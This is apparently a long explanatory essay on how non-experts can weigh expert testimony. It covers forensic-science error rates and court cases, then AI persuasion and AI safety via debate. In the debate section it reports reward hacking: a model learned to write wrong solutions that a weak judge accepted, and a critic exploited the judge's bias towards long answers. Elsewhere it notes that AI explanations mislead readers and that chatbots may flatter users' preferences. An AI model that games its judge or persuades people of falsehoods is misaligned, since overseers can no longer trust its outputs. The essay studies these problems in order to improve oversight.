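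Examiners often answered that every fingerprint is unique, which may be true but doesn't supply the missing figure. Everyone's face is different too, and people still pick out the wrong man from a blurred photograph. The FBI also doesn't require a minimum number of matching features. Its examiners declare an identification when they see more agreement than they would expect between prints from different people, so the standard depends on their own sense of how rare such agreement is.

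### Cues that all looked good

Fingerprint examiners and forensic dentists had professional certification, long experience, and colleagues who nearly always agreed with them when checking their work. They were also extremely confident. Fingerprint examiners used to testify that they were "100% certain", and some said their method had an error rate of zero. When someone discovered a mistake, examiners blamed the person who made it and said the method itself was sound, even though a court can't use the method without an examiner.

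Fingerprint examiners sounded confident partly because of a professional rule. Until 2010, the International Association for Identification, which certifies them, could review the certification of a member who testified that a match was only probable. An examiner with doubts had good reason to either claim certainty or not report a match, so jurors couldn't learn much from how sure she sounded.

Examiners could also point to decades of convictions, but their own testimony had helped to produce those convictions, so they were not an independent check on the examiners' accuracy. Suppose an examiner reports a match in 100 trials and is wrong in ten of them, and jurors who hear about a match convict 90% of the time whether or not it is correct. He will see about 90 convictions, including about nine that rest on his mistakes. If all 100 matches had been wrong, he would still have seen about 90.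 Guilty pleas have the same weakness, because an innocent defendant who hears that an expert has matched his fingerprint may still accept a deal.

DNA testing gave outsiders a way to check some of these verdicts. According to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST), it had led to the exoneration of 342 defendants. Many of them had been convicted partly because forensic experts overstated what a similarity meant. We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because lawyers looked for convictions that seemed doubtful and still had testable material. But the cases do show that a confident, certified examiner and a conviction could both be wrong.

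### The reviews

In 2009, at Congress's request, the US National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The study concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link a trace to one particular person or object. It attributed the problem to the whole system, including poor training and a shortage of research, rather than to a few bad examiners.

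The FBI reviewed its old hair testimony after DNA cleared three men whom its examiners had helped to convict. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint announcement by the FBI, the Justice Department and two groups that represent defendants, gives the first results. Prosecutors had used examiners' testimony against the defendant in 268 trials, and in 257 of them (96%) the testimony included erroneous statements. At least 35 of those defendants had received death sentences, and the review found errors in 33 of their cases. Nine of the 35 had already been executed. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or written reports.

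Wisconsin Watch (2017) describes what counted as an error. Some examiners said or implied that a hair could have come only from the defendant, which nobody can establish with a microscope. Others gave odds that no data supported. Some cited the thousands of hairs they had compared, although nobody had checked whether those comparisons were right.

The review counted exaggerations, so the 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the hairs came from someone else. An earlier FBI study, from 2002, gives better evidence on that question. In 9 of 80 cases (11%) where examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable, DNA tests showed that the hairs came from different people. To estimate the chance that an innocent person's hair would match, we would instead have to divide the nine errors by the number of comparisons in which the hairs came from different people. That number was probably well below 80, since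 police mostly submit hairs from people they already suspect.

Agreement among hair examiners was weak evidence too. The FBI had trained several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses that used some of the same flawed language. A state examiner giving a second opinion might therefore repeat what the FBI had taught.

PCAST asked for something simpler than an explanation of why each method should work. If a method depends on human judgment, researchers should give many examiners samples whose origin is known and count the mistakes. More than one group should do this, and examiners should tell juries the results. Experience, certification and consensus among practitioners can't replace those figures. The council reached these conclusions in 2016:

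| Method | What PCAST concluded |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid, though laboratories can still make mistakes |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Examiners' own judgment is unreliable; some software works within limits |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another |
| Firearms | Only one suitable study, with a false-match rate that could be as high as 1 in 46 |
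| Linking a shoeprint to one particular shoe | No suitable studies |
| Bite marks | Far from valid, and unlikely to become so |

The FBI replied that the council had invented its own criteria and overlooked published studies that met them. Attorney General Loretta Lynch declined to adopt the council's advice on what courts should admit. Before answering its critics in an addendum, PCAST (2017) asked for studies it might have missed, and the Justice Department said it had none to add. In 2021 the department argued that black-box studies are not the only way to show that a method is valid. That may be so, but a juror can't learn how often examiners report false matches unless someone has counted them.

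### Bite marks

The US standards agency NIST also reviewed bite mark analysis and finalised its findings in 2023. Its main finding, as quoted by Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, was that three assumptions lack adequate support: that everyone's teeth are unique, that skin records the differences accurately, and that examiners can interpret the marks correctly. A dentist can't identify a biter unless all three are true.

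Forensic dentists often disagree about what they are looking at. In a study presented in 2015, 39 certified forensic dentists examined photographs of 100 injuries and judged whether there was enough evidence to say if each injury was a human bite. They were unanimous in only four cases.

In AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, forensic dentists objected that NIST's review misused technical terms and made broad generalisations, and that NIST should have invited several forensic dentists with different views. Inviting them might well have improved the review's description of how forensic dentists work. But a novice can see without dental training that people who often can't agree on whether a mark is a bite are unlikely to be good at identifying the biter. If only forensic dentists could judge their method, a novice would have no better reason to trust it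 than to trust a school of astrology that certifies its own graduates.

### Four examiners and one wrong man

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer searched millions of prints and suggested 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner decided the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified this, and the head of their unit agreed.

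The Spanish police told the FBI in April that they did not think the prints matched. The FBI arrested Mayfield anyway on May 6. On May 19 an independent court-appointed expert also decided the print was his. That same day, the Spanish police announced that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI withdrew its identification five days later.

If each of the four examiners had a 1 in 600 chance of making a false match, and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong once in about 130 billion comparisons. Their errors clearly weren't independent, and the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated why.

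The main reason was that the two men's prints were unusually similar. Ten features in the Madrid print fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, so all four examiners saw the same misleading evidence. The computer had made such a resemblance more likely by searching for the closest match. By 2011 the FBI's criminal file held the prints of more than 67 million people, or about 670 million fingers. If only one finger in 100 million looked that much like the Madrid print, a file of that size would contain about seven of them. Mayfield's match, like the subscriber's ten correct predictions, was much less impressive given the number of people on the list.

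The FBI examiners also reasoned backwards. Once they had found the similarities, they began to see features in the blurred Madrid print because those features were clear in Mayfield's. They counted at least 15 points of agreement, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger.

It is less clear how much the examiners influenced one another. The unit chief admitted that his respect for his two colleagues had biased him. The official verifier declined to be interviewed, and witnesses described him as thorough and independent-minded. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error, partly because the court's expert, who did not work for the FBI, made the same mistake. But that expert also knew the FBI's conclusion, since the court had asked him to review it.

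Even if the procedure didn't cause this error, it was poor protection against errors in general. The unit chief said he had not had to resolve any disputes between examiners and verifiers since 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. That could mean that the first examiners were always right or that the verifiers almost never caught their mistakes, and a juror who hears that a colleague confirmed the match can't tell which.

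By the time the Spanish police objected, the FBI examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. One of them admitted that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from advertisements, the examiners might have looked again and found the mistake. The FBI has since introduced blind verification for cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those that depend on a single print. In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided.

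### What examiners know about the case

The psychologist Itiel Dror used the Mayfield case to test how far such knowledge can change an examiner's mind. In 2006 he and his colleagues found five experienced fingerprint examiners who had each declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Each examiner received the prints from their own case again, but a colleague told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield, and asked them to ignore this and judge the prints alone. Three now said the prints did not match, one couldn't decide, and only one still said they matched.

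In a second experiment, Dror and David Charlton gave each of six examiners eight pairs from the examiner's own old cases. Half the pairs came with a story, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed their earlier decisions on 4 of the 24 pairs with a story and 2 of the 24 without one.

These experiments are too small to show how often context changes decisions in real casework, and the Mayfield story was unusually suggestive. The second experiment also shows that examiners sometimes change their minds for no obvious reason, so it is important to compare their answers with and without the story. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on some of the same pairs after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1%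 of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became inconclusive.

*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that examiners shouldn't use everything they know about a case, such as a confession, though an examiner might think it sensible to do so. Examiners hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and judging the whole case isn't their job. Also, if an examiner declares a match partly because the suspect confessed, jurors who hear about both will count the confession twice.

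### Counting the errors

Fingerprint examiners responded to the 2009 criticism by testing themselves. The FBI and the research company Noblis ran the first large black-box study, which Bradford Ulery and colleagues published in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. Only the researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger.

Examiners declared a false match 6 times in about 4,100 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. No two examiners declared the same false match, so an independent second examiner would have caught all six. These results are much more reassuring than the Mayfield case, but the study included few pairs as deceptive as his.

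PCAST left out inconclusive answers and put the FBI study's false-match rate at 1 in 604. Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, so PCAST warned that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. The other study, from a police laboratory in Miami, had a rate of 1 in 24, although many of those errors may have been clerical.

Later results are closer to the FBI's. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a test of palm prints in which 226 examiners had a false-match rate of 0.7% and wrongly excluded the true source 9.5% of the time. In a test published in 2025, Hicklin and colleagues gave 156 examiners pairs of prints found by searching the FBI's database, as in the Mayfield case. The examiners declared false matches in about 0.2% of comparisons of prints from different people.

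A juror can understand these results without knowing how to compare fingerprints, because the researchers know the right answers and simply count the mistakes. But the participants are volunteers who know they are being tested, and they may skip questions. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* estimates that a reported error rate of 0.4% could be at least 8.4% if participants would have made mistakes more often on the questions they skipped than on those they answered.

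Many early firearms tests were easier than real cases. An examiner might receive several bullets and several guns and know that each bullet came from one of the guns, so she could match the easy ones first and work out the rest by elimination. In a real case, the gun that fired the bullet may not be among those she receives. PCAST found signs that many studies had underestimated false matches by a factor of at least 100.

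*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports a newer study that did not allow this shortcut. The study had 173 examiners make 8,640 comparisons, with guns and ammunition chosen to make the task difficult. The estimated rate of false matches was 0.656% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. About four in five examiners made no errors on either type of evidence. A small number made most of the mistakes, so a juror would want to know how the examiner in her case did on such a test.

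### What to do with "inconclusive"

Those low rates depend on how we treat answers that are neither a match nor an exclusion. For bullets from different guns, examiners in this study gave 2,842 usable answers. They declared 20 false matches and correctly excluded the gun 961 times. The other 1,861 answers were inconclusive, and in 268 of these the examiner leaned towards a match. The same answers can produce very different error rates:

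| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 20 / 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Leave them out | 20 / 981 | 2.0% |
| Count those leaning towards a match as errors | 288 / 2,842 | 10.1% |
| Count all of them as errors | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66.2% |

(The study's own figure of 0.656% is slightly below the first row because its authors used a statistical model that allows for differences between examiners.)

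Firearms examiners say that "inconclusive" is the right answer when a bullet has too few usable marks, and that it accuses nobody. This is a good reason to reject the 66% figure. Critics, including Dror and the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, reply that an examiner who knows she is being tested can avoid mistakes by answering "inconclusive" on the hard comparisons. If she would have declared a match in a real case, the test overstates her reliability.

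A juror can use the likelihood ratio to weigh a declared match without deciding whether inconclusive answers count as errors. When the bullets came from the same gun, examiners declared a match in 1,076 of 1,405 answers, or 77%. When the guns were different, they did so in 0.7% of answers. A declared match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 109. But this assumes that examiners are as cautious at work as they were in the test. If at work they declared a match whenever they leaned towards one, the rates would be 86% and 10.1%, and the ratio would drop to about 8. So the dispute is about how examiners behave when they aren't being tested. A laboratory could find out by slipping samples with known answers into ordinary casework.

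An inconclusive answer is also evidence, because examiners gave one for 65% of the bullets from different guns and only 20% of those from the same gun. A juror who hears an inconclusive answer should lower the odds that the defendant's gun fired the bullet by a factor of about three.

### What jurors believe about error

Jonathan Koehler, a law professor at Northwestern University, asked people eligible for jury service how often forensic experts declare false matches. Their median estimates were about 1 in 5.5 million for fingerprints and 1 in a million for bite marks. PCAST calculated a rate of 1 in 604 for fingerprints from the FBI study, which is around 9,000 times higher than the jurors' estimate.

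In 2019 Gianni Ribeiro and colleagues asked Australians how accurate various methods were, and got much less trusting answers than Koehler had. The average answers ranged from about 65% for voice comparison to 90% for DNA. Perhaps Koehler's participants chose enormous numbers because he asked for odds of "1 in" something. Few people have a settled figure in mind, so jurors may adopt whatever the examiner implies.

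Telling jurors the error rate can help. In an experiment that Brandon Garrett and colleagues published in 2020, about 900 mock jurors read testimony that matched a defendant's fingerprint or voice. Learning about errors made them less likely to convict on fingerprint evidence, but not on voice evidence, which they already distrusted. This makes sense because the information should change the minds of people who had expected fewer errors.

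More cautious wording has less effect on verdicts. In another of Garrett's experiments, mock jurors convicted about as often when a firearms examiner claimed a match "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" as when he claimed one outright. They convicted less often only when he said that he could not exclude the defendant's gun.

### How courts have responded

In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court went further than most. A firearms examiner had testified, without any qualification, that bullets from a murder scene came from Kobina Abruquah's revolver. By four votes to three, the court held that the trial judge should not have allowed this, and ordered a new trial. The majority discussed the study of 173 examiners in detail, including how much its false-match rate depends on the treatment of inconclusive answers. It also noted that when a second examiner looked at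 the same bullets from different guns, the two gave the same answer only 31% of the time. (Many of these disagreements were between different degrees of "inconclusive".)

Examiners in Maryland may still tell a jury that the marks on a bullet are consistent with a particular gun. Jurors most need to know how many other guns would also be consistent with the marks, and this testimony leaves that out. Federal courts have also moved toward limiting what examiners claim. A note accompanying the 2023 change to Rule 702 advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective and could be wrong.

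None of this automatically helps people already convicted. Courts value final verdicts, and an expert's testimony may have met the standards of its time. In 2013 Texas passed a law that lets courts overturn a conviction if new scientific evidence would probably have prevented it. A court used the law in 2018 to overturn the murder conviction of Steven Chaney. He had spent decades in prison after a dentist told the jury there was a one in a million chance that someone else had left a bite mark.

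Such successes are uncommon. The Texas Defender Service counted 74 applications in the law's first ten years. About one in five succeeded, none of them from death row. Charles Flores, who is on death row, wanted to use the law to challenge the testimony of a neighbour whom police had hypnotised (Runnels, 2026, *Texas death row inmate seeks to challenge hypnotized witness*). The US Supreme Court rejected his appeal in June (Ashby, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate’s hypnosis appeal*).

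The best-known case under the law is that of Robert Roberson, whom a jury sentenced to death in 2003 for killing his two-year-old daughter, Nikki. Doctors had diagnosed shaken baby syndrome, inferring violent shaking from injuries such as bleeding around the brain. This medical diagnosis has a problem similar to that of pattern comparison. Nobody can shake babies to test it, and doctors have relied partly on confessions and convictions to confirm it, although the diagnosis itself helped produce some of those. Roberson's lawyers say that Nikki died of illness and accident. The American Academy of Pediatrics still defends the diagnosis, now usually called abusive head trauma, and says that doctors consider other explanations before making it.

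In October 2024 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals overturned the conviction of Andrew Roark, who had received 35 years in another shaken baby case. Texas Public Radio's *Dallas man's shaken baby syndrome conviction overturned by Texas' highest criminal court* (2024) attributes the decision to research that casts doubt on the syndrome. Within days, the same court denied Roberson relief on procedural grounds, although his lawyers called the two cases "materially indistinguishable". He survived his execution date that month only because state legislators summoned him to testify.

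A year later, a week before Roberson's next execution date, the court changed course and blocked the execution. The Texas Tribune's *Texas court blocks execution of death row inmate Robert Roberson* (2025) reports that the court cited its decision in Roark's case and sent Roberson's back to the trial court. His conviction still stands. In April 2026 the trial judge ordered both sides to argue in writing how the Roark decision applied, according to *Seeking Justice for Robert Roberson*, a page by TCADP, which campaigns against the death penalty.

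Other courts have become more sceptical. In November 2025 New Jersey's highest court barred testimony that shaking alone had caused a baby's injuries. It applied the general acceptance test and counted biomechanical engineers, who study the forces involved, among the relevant experts. The result would have been different if only paediatricians had counted. In July 2026 a Georgia court granted Danyel Smith a new trial, and Roberson's lawyers told the Texas court about that case too. KTBB's *Roberson’s lawyers push for new hearing* reports that they filed another such notice on December 4, 2026, about a Texas prosecution that had been dismissed in September. They were still waiting for the trial court to schedule a hearing on the evidence.

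## Judging AI systems by their arguments

The juror learned something when the factory's toxicologist left two objections unanswered, because an expert who knows the subject usually has a reply. But an AI chatbot has a reply to almost everything. On request, it can write a confident page with references arguing that the solvent caused the worker's disease, and another that reads just as well arguing that it didn't.

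Goldman's step from dialectical superiority to knowledge works only if arguing well is harder for a speaker who is wrong. Suppose a chatbot can convince the juror in 95 of every 100 cases where its conclusion is true, and in 90 of every 100 where it is false. The fact that she is convinced is then almost no evidence that the conclusion is true, since the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. The chatbot's training may have covered more toxicology than either witness knows, but she can't use that to decide which of the two pages to believe.

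### What persuades people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with a human or an AI system arguing for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after practising against it. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it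 by about 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 factual claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human debater, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters who had practised. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners hardly noticed inaccuracy, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

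Most of these topics had no correct answer, so the experiments don't show that AI led people to false conclusions. Some of the AI models were also more accurate than the humans. The effect faded from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months. But a listener who treats the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case will tend to believe whoever can produce them fastest.

### Explanations that earn trust either way

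*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested whether people trust good arguments more than bad ones, using questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong, unlike those in policy conversations. More than 200 participants saw an AI system's answers, some right with sound explanations and others wrong with misleading ones. They reported nearly the same trust in both.

Most readers based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or their opinion of the system. Misleading explanations worked best on harder questions and when they resembled expert writing. They worked better in medicine and business than in mathematics, where readers may find it easier to check a step. So trust was least informative in the kind of case where novices most need help.

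Many chatbots also display some of their "reasoning", the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this text encourages people to defer to the system. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make it read like a person thinking, which gives users who already believe that AI is cleverer than they are a reason to let it decide. But the text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. Lack and colleagues contrast this with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish, because its owner can check the prediction against a clock and soon learns how far to trust it.

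This argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often visible reasoning makes people defer. Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for their reasons at all. That seems to go too far, because a list of reasons, unlike a bare answer, may contain a quotation or a sum that the juror can check. She should treat the list as a set of further claims, rather than as a record of how the system worked out the answer.

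### A second system to argue back

If one AI system can argue for anything, a second one might be able to show where it goes wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In an AI debate, two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The debate judge, a less informed person or model, decides which system said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses.

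"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to think of passports herself, because each system has a reason to bring up whatever would weaken the other's case.

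Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. After many debates, a system that wins by telling the truth should answer truthfully even when nobody is arguing against it. The plan depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where that claim holds.

"AI Safety via Debate" also offers some theoretical support for debate. Suppose the judge is a computer program that can do only quick checks. If one system shows the judge a proposed solution, the judge can settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. If two systems debate for a moderate number of rounds, and both play perfectly, the judge can settle a much larger class of questions, called PSPACE. A computer could answer these questions with a moderate amount of memory, though the calculation might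 take longer than the age of the universe.

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can test a system's claim without repeating all the work. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose a system claims that there are 170. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if the system's two counts add up to 170, at least one must be wrong. The opponent points to a wrong one, and the system has to split that half again. After about ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Apart from that check, the judge only has to add the counts. For primes below a billion, the same procedure takes about 30 splits.

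Irving and colleagues describe the theory as an analogy. A human judge makes mistakes, and a dispute about a liver may never come down to one number. In their only experiment, a very simple one, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, so the judge could rely on what they revealed. A debate in words also needs something the judge can rely on, or each side can invent its evidence.

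### One false step that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent always knew which half contained the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) points out that the original theory assumed the honest side had an unrealistic amount of computing power. With less computing power, an honest system may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake.

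Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest system claims that the number is itself prime. It divides all the possible factors up to the number's square root into a thousand ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the opponent can know that the conclusion is false. But only one of the thousand claims is false, and finding it means factoring the number, which is impractical. If the opponent has to pick out the false claim, it can only guess, and it will be right once in a thousand tries. (Here the judge could run the quick test herself, but few disputes come with one.)

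Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A long assessment of the risk from a solvent could have the same form, with one flawed step among hundreds of plausible ones.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, such as 99.9% for each of the thousand ranges, and no longer has to say which is false. The prover then has to challenge one of those probabilities, and the debate continues about that claim. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't show that any estimate is badly wrong, so it gains nothing by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it.

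Some honest arguments also fail. If an argument needs a thousand independent steps, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is about 37%. The guarantee covers arguments whose conclusions still hold when the estimates change slightly, so an honest prover has to find one of those. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

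### Debate with human judges

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer. That answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

Most experiments from 2022 to 2024 used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters had read the story and could show verified quotations from it to the judge, who hadn't read it, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Very short debates didn't help in 2022, but longer ones beat consultancy in 2023 and 2024. The advantage shrank when judges could see the text too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) interprets this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding the relevant passage rather than from testing the argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates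 With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that self-play training made judges more accurate, and expects further gains only if models get better at refuting arguments as well as making them.

More recent experiments are closer to the juror's situation. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The researchers filtered a collection of fact-checked claims with an AI model, then selected 121 that were hard to judge by hand-picking from the results. Each judge took part in several sessions, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage was clear for people with mainstream views,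 but could have been due to chance for the sceptics.

In the consultancy sessions, judges sided with the single AI advocate 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The likelihood ratio is 84/63, or about 1.3, so being convinced by the consultant would raise a person's confidence that it was right from 50% to only 57%. Judges were much more confident than that. Their stated confidence after consultancy had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debate, their score was 0.231, only slightly better than 0.25.

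In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For each subject, they took ten true statements from reliable sources and wrote a plausible false alternative to each. People chose the statement they believed, then either read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

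| Experiment | Judgments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, groups of three after debate | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 changed from right to wrong. This is good evidence that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, but much weaker evidence that the judges' final answers are reliable. More than two in five of those answers were still wrong, and with a sample this small, the true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

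The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. In groups this small, a gap like the one between 57.6% and 48.8% would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. The clearest harm from consultancy was that people's confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy didn't rise.

No experts checked the statements, and some pairs were so similar that a judge could understand the subject fairly well and still choose wrongly. In one pair, both statements said the pandemic had interrupted black hole imaging in 2020, and the false one added that scientists also saw a lack of progress.

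The 65.3% is the accuracy of groups whose members never met. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to the votes of those who were more confident. With simple majority voting, the groups were right 62.5% of the time. About 61% of individual judgments were right after debate, and by Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority of three independent people with that accuracy would be right 67% of the time. So the groups did about as well as we would expect from voting alone. When people discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy didn't change.

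Debate's effect on AI judges varied widely. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that many AI judges already knew the facts and so had little to gain from debate.

### Learning the judge's mistakes

The debaters in these two studies had no special training to win over their judges. A system rewarded for convincing a particular judge can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training. One model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged them and rewarded the ones it accepted.

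Without a critic to argue against its solutions, the first model's rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly. Its more important benefit was that accuracy then held steady, since nobody could tell when to stop training in a subject without known answers.

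The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle point. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them, and they cite a similar experiment in which critics learned to win with spurious objections. A length limit also removed AI's advantage over the human debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so a novice may do well to ask for short arguments.

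Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps, using five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and criticised it, and the weaker one judged. Debate improved the judging over consultancy for three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and made no difference for the other two.

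In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a mathematics test and says that debate helps once the judge's ability is above a threshold.

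The juror could easily find a critic that knows more toxicology than she does, but checking its objections would be harder. Someone judging computer code can run the program on the input that the critic says will break it, but the juror can't observe what would have happened to the worker without the solvent.

### When an AI system's argument is evidence

An argument from an AI system is evidence for its conclusion to the extent that the system would have struggled to argue as well for a false one. The juror can roughly test this by asking the system to argue the opposite side. If the second argument convinces her as much as the first, she should go back to the odds she started with. She could ask the system which side is right instead of assigning it one, but if its training rewarded pleasing answers, it may favour whichever side she seems to prefer.

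A novice can give more weight to the parts of an argument that she can check. If a critic says that the system has misquoted a report, she can look at the report, and it doesn't matter how well the critic writes or why it objected. An argument that survives a capable critic deserves some extra confidence, but less if the argument is long, because the critic may have missed a bad step.

Suppose the juror were allowed to put the solvent case to two AI systems. The one arguing for the worker says that the air monitor hung beside an open loading door, which the juror can confirm from a photograph. It also says that the solvent passes through skin quickly enough to matter, and cites an experiment for the rate. She can check that the experiment exists and reports that rate, but the other system replies that the researchers used damaged skin, which absorbs more. She now has a much narrower question,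 about one experiment on skin rather than the worker's liver, but she may still need a toxicologist to answer it.

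## Agreement among AI systems

If the juror can't find a toxicologist to settle the question about skin, she could spend an hour putting it to one chatbot thirty times, or to chatbots from nine different companies. If they all answered that the solvent passes through skin quickly enough to matter, the value of that apparent consensus would depend, as it does with toxicologists, on how likely they would have been to agree if the answer were wrong.

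### Thirty copies of one model

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so asking again can produce a different answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much averaging repeated answers reduces error. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions asking for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the copies' errors on each question had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

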